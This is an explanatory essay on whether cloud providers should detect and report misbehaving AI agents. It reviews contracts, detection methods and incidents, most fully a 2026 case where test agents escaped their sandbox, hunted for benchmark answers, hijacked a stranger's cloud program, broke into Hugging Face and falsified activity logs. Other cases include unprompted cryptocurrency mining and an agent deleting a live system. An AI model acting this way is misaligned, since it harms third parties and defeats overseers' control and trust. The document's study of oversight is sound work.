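# Should cloud providers have to detect and report misbehaving AI agents?

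## Cloud providers, their tenants and the agents they run

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Agents often run on computers owned by a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google that rents out computing power, storage or ready-made places to run code. If an agent breaks into a system or spends money that nobody gave it, the cloud provider may hold the only record that neither the agent nor its owner could have altered. Some researchers therefore want the law to require cloud providers to identify their customers, look for harm, stop it and report it to the authorities. Providers' contracts already allow them to do much of this, but providers seldom have to do it under those contracts.

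### What a cloud provider sells

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), issued by the US standards agency, describes on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". A tenant, meaning a customer whose software runs on a cloud provider's machines, can therefore rent a hundred machines overnight without speaking to anyone. How much the provider can then control and see depends on what the tenant rented.

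The simplest cloud product is a bare machine. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after the building, the hardware and the software that divides one physical computer among several tenants. The tenant looks after everything above that, including the operating system, programs and firewall settings. AWS calls these responsibilities security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud, respectively. The provider mostly has metadata about the tenant's activity, such as identity, payment, hours used and network connections. Because it owns the hardware, it could often also access the content, which is whatever the tenant stores or computes, unless the tenant has encrypted it or uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it.

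One level up, the tenant hands over a program and the provider runs it. The provider picks the machine, maintains the operating system and starts the program when an event triggers it, so it holds the code and knows when each run began and ended. Companies now sell versions of this service made for agents. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that the provider of such a service supplies the engine that coordinates the agent, a catalogue of tools and a means of overriding the agent, while the customer sets the agent's tasks and limits. Such a provider can have much more direct access to the agent's individual actions than one that rents out a bare machine.

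At the third level, the tenant rents access to a model. It sends text, the provider runs the model on it and sends text back, and the provider's systems handle all of this text in readable form. Some providers already monitor it. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over its customers' use of generative AI and may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for staff to review. For models that it labels "Advanced AI", among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also agree to share that data with Anthropic. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day logging, and others can apply for an exemption. Even with these exemptions, this is general monitoring, which means watching all customers without a specific reason to suspect any of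 them, and it is based only on contracts.

An agent's owner can mix the levels, renting a bare machine from one company and a model from another. Each company then sees only part of what the agent does. The model's host sees what the agent asked and what the model answered, and the machine's host sees which computers the agent contacted.

### What the contracts already allow

Opening an AWS account requires a valid email address and form of payment. The tenant is then responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. That includes the actions of an intruder or of an agent that exceeds its instructions. The tenant also promises to defend AWS and cover its losses if a third party makes a claim over the tenant's use of the service. For most other claims between the two, the agreement caps liability at the previous twelve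 months' fees. These terms settle who bears the cost between AWS and the tenant, but they can't bind a third party whose systems an agent damaged, because that party never agreed to them.

Cloud providers also publish acceptable-use policies, which list what tenants may not do. AWS's policy forbids illegal activity and violating the security of any network or computer, and AWS "may investigate any suspected violation" and disable whatever breaks the rules. Google Cloud has added a line that expressly applies its policy to AI agents. Microsoft tells customers who build agents on its service that they are responsible for complying with laws and safety standards.

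Cloud providers have broad powers to intervene. AWS can suspend a tenant as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the tenant's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. The AWS service terms set a slower procedure for content that breaks the law or AWS's rules. AWS notifies the tenant and may disable the content after two business days. Outsiders can use a form to send the AWS Trust & Safety team an abuse report, which is a complaint that a machine on the provider's network is doing harm.

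Nearly all of these clauses allow the provider to act but don't require it to. They set no deadline for investigating, and they give victims no rights to enforce. AWS also promises not to look at a tenant's content except to run the service or comply with the law, and not to give it to any government or third party unless that is necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. So an AWS employee who suspects that a tenant's agent is attacking a hospital has clear authority to shut off the machine, but much less freedom to give its files to the police without being asked. A statutory duty to report would change this without a new contract, because the exception for complying with the law would then apply.

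### One agent and its chain of companies

Suppose a furniture importer sets up an agent to follow up on late shipments. The importer is the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and is responsible for it. The importer rents a small machine from a cloud provider and installs a program on it. At each step, the program sends a description of the current situation to a model, receives the next action and carries it out. A model developer trained the model and serves it over the internet. The agent reads the importer's mail, logs in to shipping lines' booking sites and pays port fees. One night, the agent enters a part of a shipping line's system that the importer has no right to use.

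Five parties now hold pieces of the record.

| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The prompts and responses, and the account that paid for them | An independent view of what happened; results arrive only as the importer's program relays them |
| Operator (the importer) | The instructions, their purpose, and any activity log it chose to keep | Records of anything it did not set out to log |
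| Cloud provider | Account and payment details, running hours, network connections; also the agent's files, which it has promised not to read | The instructions and their purpose |
| Services the agent called | The log-in, the requests and the network address they came from | Knowledge of whether a person or an agent was using the log-in |
| Victim (the shipping line) | Evidence of the intrusion and a network address | The name behind the address |

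The most obvious reason to involve cloud providers is that a victim can trace an agent only as far as a network address belonging to the provider, and the provider is the party that can match that address to an account.

A good log kept by the operator would show more. CoSAI asks that an agent's records include its identity, each tool it used and the settings, its messages to other agents, any human overrides and its attempts to cross a boundary. But the operator may not keep such a log, or the agent may be able to change it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. The log may well be stored on the cloud provider's machines, since the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, lists logging among the parts of cloud infrastructure for AI. It is then the tenant's content, and the promise not to read it applies. By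 contrast, the provider makes billing records and its own network records for its own purposes, and an agent inside a rented machine would ordinarily have no way to edit them.

When an agent depends on several suppliers, there are also several parties who could be to blame for a failure. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out that an enterprise relying on an agent has to establish which model, tools and other agents took part in its work, because each influences the result. According to CoSAI, after a failure the model's supplier tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider points to the tenant, and the application's developers cite the model's limits. CoSAI proposes naming exactly one accountable party for each component. When the tenant rents a bare machine, this scheme leaves the tenant accountable at every layer and gives the cloud provider only a supporting role in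 finding AI tools that a company's staff use without approval.

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They concluded that cloud providers and companies serving models hold many of the most telling traces, while other organisations do the monitoring for AI safety risks. Their detection methods are exploratory, and they had no confirmed case of lost control to test them on. The mismatch they describe follows from who keeps which records, so it doesn't depend on those methods.

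### Four situations that look alike from outside

An AI agent can misbehave in several ways, which would look very different to a cloud provider. It may commit a crime such as fraud, or gain unauthorised access to a computer, which is usually also a crime. It may use resources that nobody granted it, for instance by renting more machines on its operator's card. Or it may act against its operator's instructions without breaking any law. A provider is unlikely to recognise this last kind from outside, because it doesn't know the instructions. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at AWS that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Engineers also delete and rebuild systems on purpose, and the machine's traffic would look much the same.

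Who is behind the agent matters at least as much as what it did. Most cases fit one of four situations, and an invented example illustrates each.

A tenant's own agent may exceed its instructions. For example, a chain of dental clinics might tell an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent might start deleting old X-rays. The tenant is honest, easy to reach and would badly want to know. The provider may not be able to tell that anything is wrong, but if it can, a phone call to the clinics may be enough.

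A tenant may use an agent to do harm. For example, a fraudster might rent machines with a stolen card and have an agent write to pensioners, pretending to be their bank. Warning this tenant would tip them off. The provider must judge whether it has enough evidence to close the account, and whether to tell the authorities without telling the customer.

An outsider's agent might take over a tenant's machine, for example by breaking into a school district's web server and using it to attack other networks. The account is genuine and the district is a victim, although terms like AWS's make it responsible for what the intruder does. Suspending the account would stop the attacks but also take down the district's website. The difficulty in this case is containing the harm with the least disruption to the tenant.

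An agent's cloud account can end up with no person responsible for it. For example, a start-up might close while its trading agent keeps earning enough to pay the monthly bill, and the provider's warnings go unread. The provider then has to decide whether the lack of a responsible customer is reason enough to close the account. Milder versions of this problem seem to be common. *Who Can Say No?* reports a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and *Who Can Say No?* treats the figures as rough. Those agents ran inside organisations that could be held responsible for them. In the most extreme case, an agent escapes the system it started in and acquires its own resources. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June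 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities this requires, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly.

On the first night, all four cases might look the same to a provider, because in each one it would see a machine behaving oddly. A phone call is the right response for the dental clinics, but it is a mistake with the fraudster and useless with the defunct start-up.

### Five duties

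Proposals to make cloud providers responsible for agents tend to conflate five separate duties: to identify, watch, act, report and pay for harm.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for such duties. It argues that the law should require providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules against violators. Heim and colleagues treat reporting separately, and expect that in many cases a provider would hold information internally until an existing legal power required its release. The paper is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Training or serving one takes so much computing that a provider can identify the relevant customers by how much they use and leave everyone else alone. This method would miss the furniture importer, whose agent uses a model over the internet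 and needs only a small machine. A duty aimed at agents could therefore reach far more tenants than Heim and colleagues had in mind.

Identification means knowing who the tenant is and who controls the account. It could also cover individual agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises proposals by Alan Chan and colleagues for identifiers that would tie an agent's actions to that agent and its user. Identification would help most with the fraudster and the ownerless account. In the case of the hijacked school server, it would name the school, not the hijacker.

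Requiring a cloud provider to watch its tenants can mean general monitoring or a closer look at one tenant after a complaint. Requiring it to keep records demands less than either, since record keeping, as Heim and colleagues classify it, involves collecting information without actively checking it. A provider could store connection records for a year and open them only when an investigator asks.

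A provider can act against a misbehaving agent by slowing, isolating, suspending or closing the account that runs it. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, because providers do it routinely. At the time of their paper, providers could cut off a particular model everywhere it ran only if they looked at customers' code or data.

A report can go to the tenant, the victim, other providers or a government office. It needs to go to the tenant in the case of the dental clinics, but in the fraud case it may need to go to any of the others instead.

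Liability for harm influences providers indirectly, since a company that must pay for damage has a reason to watch for it even if no rule requires it to.

A legislator could impose only some of these five duties, and only on certain providers or for certain tenants. A provider might have to act on a credible abuse report without having to monitor for abuse, or keep records without having to read them. One option is to rely on contracts, which already make tenants responsible for their accounts and let providers suspend those accounts. Heim and colleagues would require providers to use several of their powers, at least for the largest AI customers. A middle course would require providers to know their customers, keep records and respond to specific complaints, but would not require general monitoring. Others would place the main burden on operators and model developers, who know more about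 what an agent was told to do. Bollinger and colleagues want infrastructure providers to share data, under structured arrangements, with monitors independent of the AI companies.

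## Who noticed, and who was told, in recent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the way, they took over a program that a stranger was running on Modal, a New York cloud provider. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal have all published accounts. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. OpenAI took another week to realise that its agents were responsible, and Modal has not said that it noticed anything.

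### From 8 to 21 July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a standard test that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test and went looking for them. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

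OpenAI, which operated the agents and had their instructions and the fullest logs of anyone, saw warning signs three times and underestimated them. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue. On 5 July a second alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

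The agents reached the public internet on 8 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later determined that the first recovered command the agents ran with full control of the Modal customer's program was from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. The agents used that program as a base for the next four days.

On Saturday 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

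Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off access on Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

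The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity in its research systems. The agents that triggered it were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their activity had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the investigation led OpenAI's staff to an account at an outside storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. From these matches, the two companies could see that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

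In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fits the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters had reported that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. The dates in OpenAI's later report support Reuters on the order of events.

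### Modal and the other hosts

Modal, which runs programs for its customers, explains in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that one customer had put an application online that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents took control of the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran, but did not get into Modal's platform or other customers' programs. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its own account on 29 July to make clear that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised.

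The storage service is still anonymous, and OpenAI calls it "Organization 1". OpenAI says the agents used one customer's account there from 9 to 13 July to keep stolen credentials and other files, and it found no sign of harm to the service beyond that account. In all, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only looked at the other two, according to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*.

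Hugging Face was the victim of the campaign and also hosted part of it, because the agents kept some of their own material in public datasets on its site.

Modal's note does not make clear whether the company noticed the intrusion before someone told it. The note mentions no alert and does not give the date Modal learned of the intrusion. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, also gave no date in his statement, which Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* carried on 28 July. He said that Modal was "aware" of the customer's open application and that the agent had used it. His statement came 19 days after the agents took over the application and after the release of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline that at first referred to Modal only as a third-party provider.

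The handling of the logs also suggests that Modal did not raise the alarm. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face describes retrieving some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while fighting the intrusion. Hugging Face used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The summary does not mention Modal handing anything over. A cloud provider that had caught the agents would also have had good commercial reasons to say so, as Hugging Face did. This is not proof, because a company whose customer has been caught up in a criminal inquiry may have been advised to say little. On the public evidence, though, Modal probably learned of the intrusion from somebody else.

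It would not have been easy for Modal to spot, because the application existed to run strangers' code and routinely received unfamiliar code from unknown addresses.

### What a check on the customer would have found

A know-your-customer check, a procedure borrowed from banking, verifies who a customer is and who controls the account. If Modal had been required to run one, it would have learned the name of whoever set up the open application. That person had no known connection with OpenAI and had done nothing worse than leave the application open.

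The name still isn't public. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the application was linked to CyberGym, an older test from the same Berkeley group, and Modal declined to comment on the link. Many developers set up their own copies of CyberGym to test their models. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, said in an interview in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) that he did not know who had set up this copy. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its timeline to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application and that the test's maintainers were not involved.

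The storage service's records would likewise have led to a customer whose log-in the agents had used. OpenAI's own research systems ran at least partly on a public cloud. A check by that cloud's provider would have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI, which would have reassured people.

Knowing the tenant would still have been useful, because Modal could have contacted them, and they could have closed the application or said that the traffic wasn't theirs. But the clues that led to the operator were connection records, namely the server name and the storage account that turned up in two companies' investigations. For tracing an agent that has taken over someone else's machine, a duty to keep such records would help more than a duty to verify customers.

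When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because the requests were full of the attacker's commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and did the analysis on its own machines.

### What earlier notice could have changed

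The agents were on Modal's machines for about two days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. This is the best argument for making cloud providers monitor for misbehaving agents. If Modal had stopped the application on 9 July, the agents would have lost the machines they were working from before the worst of the damage.

Stopping one program would probably have slowed the agents down, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented the intrusion, because they might have found another way in. OpenAI's report describes agents that reached Hugging Face by other routes, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists several kinds of public web service that they used.

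Sharing information faster after 13 July would have had a clearer benefit. OpenAI kept running ExploitGym until its own alert on 19 July. That day, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had been told on 13 July, it could have stopped the tests nearly a week sooner. Hugging Face had told the police and then the public, which is more than many victims do, but neither step got the right clue to OpenAI, the only company that could recognise it. Dubach advises that whoever is responsible for an incident should have a tested way to contact affected third parties, and that each party should keep logs that let the others reconstruct what happened.

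It is unclear who should have made that call. The storage service held an account that both investigations needed, but there is no public sign that it knew of any misuse before 19 July. A duty to report would have had no effect until someone noticed the misuse.

### Three cases with different first witnesses

In one earlier case, the first warning did come from a cloud provider. At the end of 2025, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a paper about ROME, a model it had trained to work as an agent. During training, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters traffic for the provider's customers, reported a burst of violations from the team's servers. Some looked like attempts to reach internal systems, others like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring, it compared their times with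 its training records and found that they coincided with actions the agent had taken without being asked.

The firewall detected a problem from network metadata alone, but the team needed its own records to establish that an agent was the cause. The case is encouraging for supporters of monitoring by cloud providers, although the provider and the tenant belonged to the same corporate group. The tenant was also honest, so alerting it did no harm.

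Anthropic, a model developer, was the first to notice the espionage campaign that it detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November. It judged with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the campaign's extent. It closed the accounts involved as it found them, told the affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

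Anthropic could do this because it served the model and could see what the attackers asked it to do. It didn't name the companies whose machines ran the attackers' other tools, and security researchers complained that its report left out the network addresses that would have let others search their own records. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on rented machines, no model developer would have been watching. The cloud provider would have been the only supplier able to see any of the operation, and it would have seen much less than Anthropic did.

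In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Part of such a delay can come before the company realises what its agent did. Monitoring by the portal's host might have shortened that part, whereas a legal duty to report would shorten only the time the company then takes to tell anyone.

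### How much a handful of cases can show

Such incidents are no longer isolated. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing. But four cases are too few to show legislators how often cloud providers notice first. They show only that a victim can detect an agent before the host does, that a customer check can uncover another victim, and that a provider's firewall can detect an agent its owner had missed.

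The sample is also skewed in more than one direction. Most of what is known comes from what model developers chose to publish, so the cases lean towards agents whose developers were monitoring them. A cloud provider that spots an abused account and suspends it usually has nothing to announce, so these successes don't become public cases. The sample also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and agents with no responsible owner. In all four cases, investigators could identify a company or group behind the agent.

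Public incident databases don't show how often the cloud provider was the first to know about an incident. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both rely heavily on news reports. Entries in the AI Incident Database list the alleged developer, the deployer and those harmed, but have no standard field for the company whose computers ran the system.

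Most of what is known about even the well-documented July incident comes from what the companies involved chose to disclose. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a period that ends on 13 July, before OpenAI noticed anything, so there is no comparable outside account of how OpenAI made the connection. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Prosecutors may reveal more, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states have told it to preserve documents.

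The table lists each host in the July incident separately because the same agents put each one in a different position. Unless an entry says otherwise, each time runs from the first known misuse of that host to when someone first noticed it.

| Host | Situation from the host's side | First to notice | Time elapsed | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research systems, July 2026 | Operator's own agents exceeded their instructions | OpenAI, after earlier alerts that it underestimated | 11 days to the alert of 19 July, 12 to the link with Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July |
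| Modal, July 2026 | Outsider's agents took over a tenant's program | Probably Hugging Face | About 4 days | Modal by 28 July at the latest; no public date for the tenant |
| Unnamed storage service, July 2026 | Outsider's agents used a tenant's account | OpenAI or Hugging Face | At most 11 days | OpenAI said on 28 July that it would notify the services involved |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Outsider's agents broke into the host itself | Hugging Face | About 2 days | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July |
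| Alibaba Cloud (ROME), published December 2025 | Tenant's own agent exceeded its instructions | The cloud provider's firewall | Not published | The tenant's training team |
| Anthropic, serving the model, 2025 | Customer used an agent to do harm | Anthropic | Start not published; about 2 months from detection to disclosure | Affected organisations and authorities first, the public on 13 November |
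| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Outsider's agent broke into the portal | Not the Australian government | About 3 months until the government knew | The Australian government in September |

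## What a cloud provider can see, and how well it can detect harm

A provider's chance of catching a misbehaving agent depends on which records it has and how far the agent's activity differs from what honest tenants do. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged ROME's cryptocurrency mining, while the agents' commands at Modal may have looked like any other stranger's code. Researchers have measured some kinds of detection quite well, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether a chip is training a model or a PC is running an agent.

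### Accounts, payments and hours

Providers have account and billing records at every level of service. According to Heim and colleagues, these typically include names, addresses, card details, network addresses, device identifiers and times of access. Such records can suggest that the wrong person controls an account, for instance when someone logs in from a new country or when twenty accounts share one device. They are little help in telling whether a person or a program is acting. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log records its actions as that person's.

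Customers can fake much of their account information but would find it very hard to alter the provider's own record of which machines they rented and for how long. A provider can use that record to estimate how many operations a customer could have run, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the hours of use, and the fraction of top speed that real work achieves. Heim and colleagues apply this method to 10^26 operations, the size at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. A customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34 per cent of top speed, and few customers are billed for anywhere near that much use.

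Agents whose models run elsewhere, like the furniture importer's, use comparatively little memory. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that the basic program used about 185 megabytes of memory, with short bursts well above that. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that 512 isolated agent workspaces running at once used about 5 per cent of one large server's memory.

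Agents don't have a typical pattern of resource use either. In *AgentCgroup*, demand varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task. *AgentLens* (2026) found that peak memory depended far more on the framework, the ready-made code that runs an agent, than on the task. A provider monitoring memory might therefore learn which framework a tenant uses but very little about what the agent is doing.

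Billing records help detect harm that consists of using resources. An agent that rents forty extra machines on its operator's card causes an obvious jump in that tenant's bill. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also suggest looking for unusual spikes in the computing a tenant spends on running models, because some misuse, such as searching code for security holes, benefits from a lot of computing. But they are unsure whether such spikes are rare enough to stand out, and whether they will stay rare.

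### Power and processor patterns

Because a provider owns the hardware at every level of service, it can also measure how hard its chips are working. These measurements are mainly useful when a tenant's work runs on AI chips.

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was still an open question whether anyone could reliably distinguish between training AI models, running finished ones and non-AI computing. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that recognised AI work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university cluster. They doubted that the classifiers would do as well on a commercial cloud. Researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than real customers use. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent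 customer to a regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, added that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate.

Two later studies supplied better numbers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. They ran 162 different jobs 1,404 times in total on nine chip models. The jobs included training, chatbots answering questions, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else, and its overall accuracy was 98.2 per cent. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of training that someone who knew how it worked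 had disguised in ways it had not seen before.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs, they identified with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other computing. Software on the machine can't falsify what the probe measures, but every machine needs its own probe.

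These results matter for rules on large training runs but are much less relevant to agents, which normally don't train models. An agent whose model runs elsewhere may not use an AI chip at all. If a tenant does run its own model, the power readings may show that the model is answering requests, but not whether it is writing a newsletter or a fraudulent letter. Covert cryptocurrency mining is an exception because the computation itself is the misuse. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processor counters to look for it.

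### Network connections

A provider that rents out a bare machine carries all of the machine's traffic, so it can see which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data passes. Encryption usually hides the content. Regular exchanges with a model developer's servers would suggest that the tenant is running an agent.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well such clues identify agents on one Windows workstation. They built 12 artificial agents and what they call behavioural twins, the same programs connected to an ordinary online service instead of an AI model. Two rules that looked only at behaviour, such as whether a program kept a remote connection open and ran commands, flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checked connections against a list of 184 entries for AI services, flagged none of the twins and found each agent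 in most of five repeated runs. But it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

This was a small test, and the detector ran inside the computer with full privileges, which a cloud provider often lacks. It could identify which program had opened each connection and monitor what else that program was doing. A provider that monitors only the network sees an encrypted connection, often to an address that many unrelated services share.

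The timing of encrypted traffic can also help identify which agent is producing it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise particular agents from this timing, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combined timing with connection and browser details to tell web agents apart. The 2025 paper treats such identification as an attack on privacy, because an eavesdropper who learns which agents people use can infer things about those people. A provider using the same technique could infer the same things about its tenants.

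Knowing that a customer runs an AI agent doesn't narrow the search for harm much, because so many honest customers run them too. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that between 22 and 29 per cent of some 128,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already used coding agents. The destination and volume of a customer's traffic are more likely to reveal harm. A machine that suddenly probes thousands of addresses or contacts a cryptocurrency-mining service looks suspicious whether or not an AI model controls it. Bollinger and colleagues expect an agent that spreads from machine to machine to look like a swarm of bots on the network. A provider could respond to such a swarm without knowing what was directing it, but if a law covered only AI agents, the provider would first have to determine whether one was involved.

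Cloud providers can see much less evidence of quieter harm. When the importer's agent entered a forbidden part of the shipping line's system, the provider would have seen just another encrypted session with a company the importer dealt with every day.

### Calls to the provider's control systems

When a tenant starts a machine, creates a log-in or deletes stored files, the request goes through the provider's control systems, which can keep a record of it. *LEGION* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate security incidents, gives the agents a tool for searching such records from AWS, Microsoft and Google. The tool sorts entries into management, data, network, log-in and monitoring events, and shows whether each request succeeded. An investigator can also list every request that a given identity made.

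These may be the most useful metadata for spotting a misbehaving agent, and the provider can see them without opening any files. The dental clinics' agent would produce a burst of deletions under one identity. An agent acquiring more machines would have to request them, and one testing the limits of its permissions might be refused repeatedly.

The provider still can't see what the tenant wanted, so these records alone might not have distinguished the AWS coding agent's mistake from deliberate maintenance. *Five Primitives* similarly notes that network controls can let an agent reach a payments service but can't restrict which payments it makes, because those details are inside the request.

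Such logs also record actions only after they have happened. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) observes that by the time somebody reads an alert about a deleted backup, the backup is gone. A waiting period before deletions became final would help the dental clinics more than a faster alert.

Cloud logs also have gaps. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that Google always logs administrative actions, but the customer has to enable most logs of who read or changed data. Commands that an agent runs inside a rented machine don't ordinarily reach the provider's control systems, so an intruder who stays inside the machine may leave no trace in those systems' logs.

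### Prompts and outputs

A model's host can read prompts and responses that may include the agent's instructions, plans and requests to use tools. The host therefore has some chance of recognising when an agent exceeds its instructions.

*Beyond Training* compares the documentation of four large model services, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, as it stood in May 2026. All four recorded how much text went in and out with each request and tied requests to an authenticated account. OpenAI kept logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, but customers could arrange for their content to be left out of those logs. How much a service could reconstruct after an incident therefore depended partly on the customer's contract.

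Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a more selective system. Software would check requests, and the provider would keep and inspect particular logs only when a very precise filter suggested a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They think this might require advances in confidential computing for tenants who rent hardware and run their own models, and they question whether monitoring on such a scale would be legal or commercially viable.

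The company that can best see an agent's purpose may also have no control over the machine the agent runs on. If the importer's model developer saw the agent planning to enter the shipping line's system, the developer could refuse further requests, but only the importer or its cloud provider could stop the machine.

### The four roles, applied to agents

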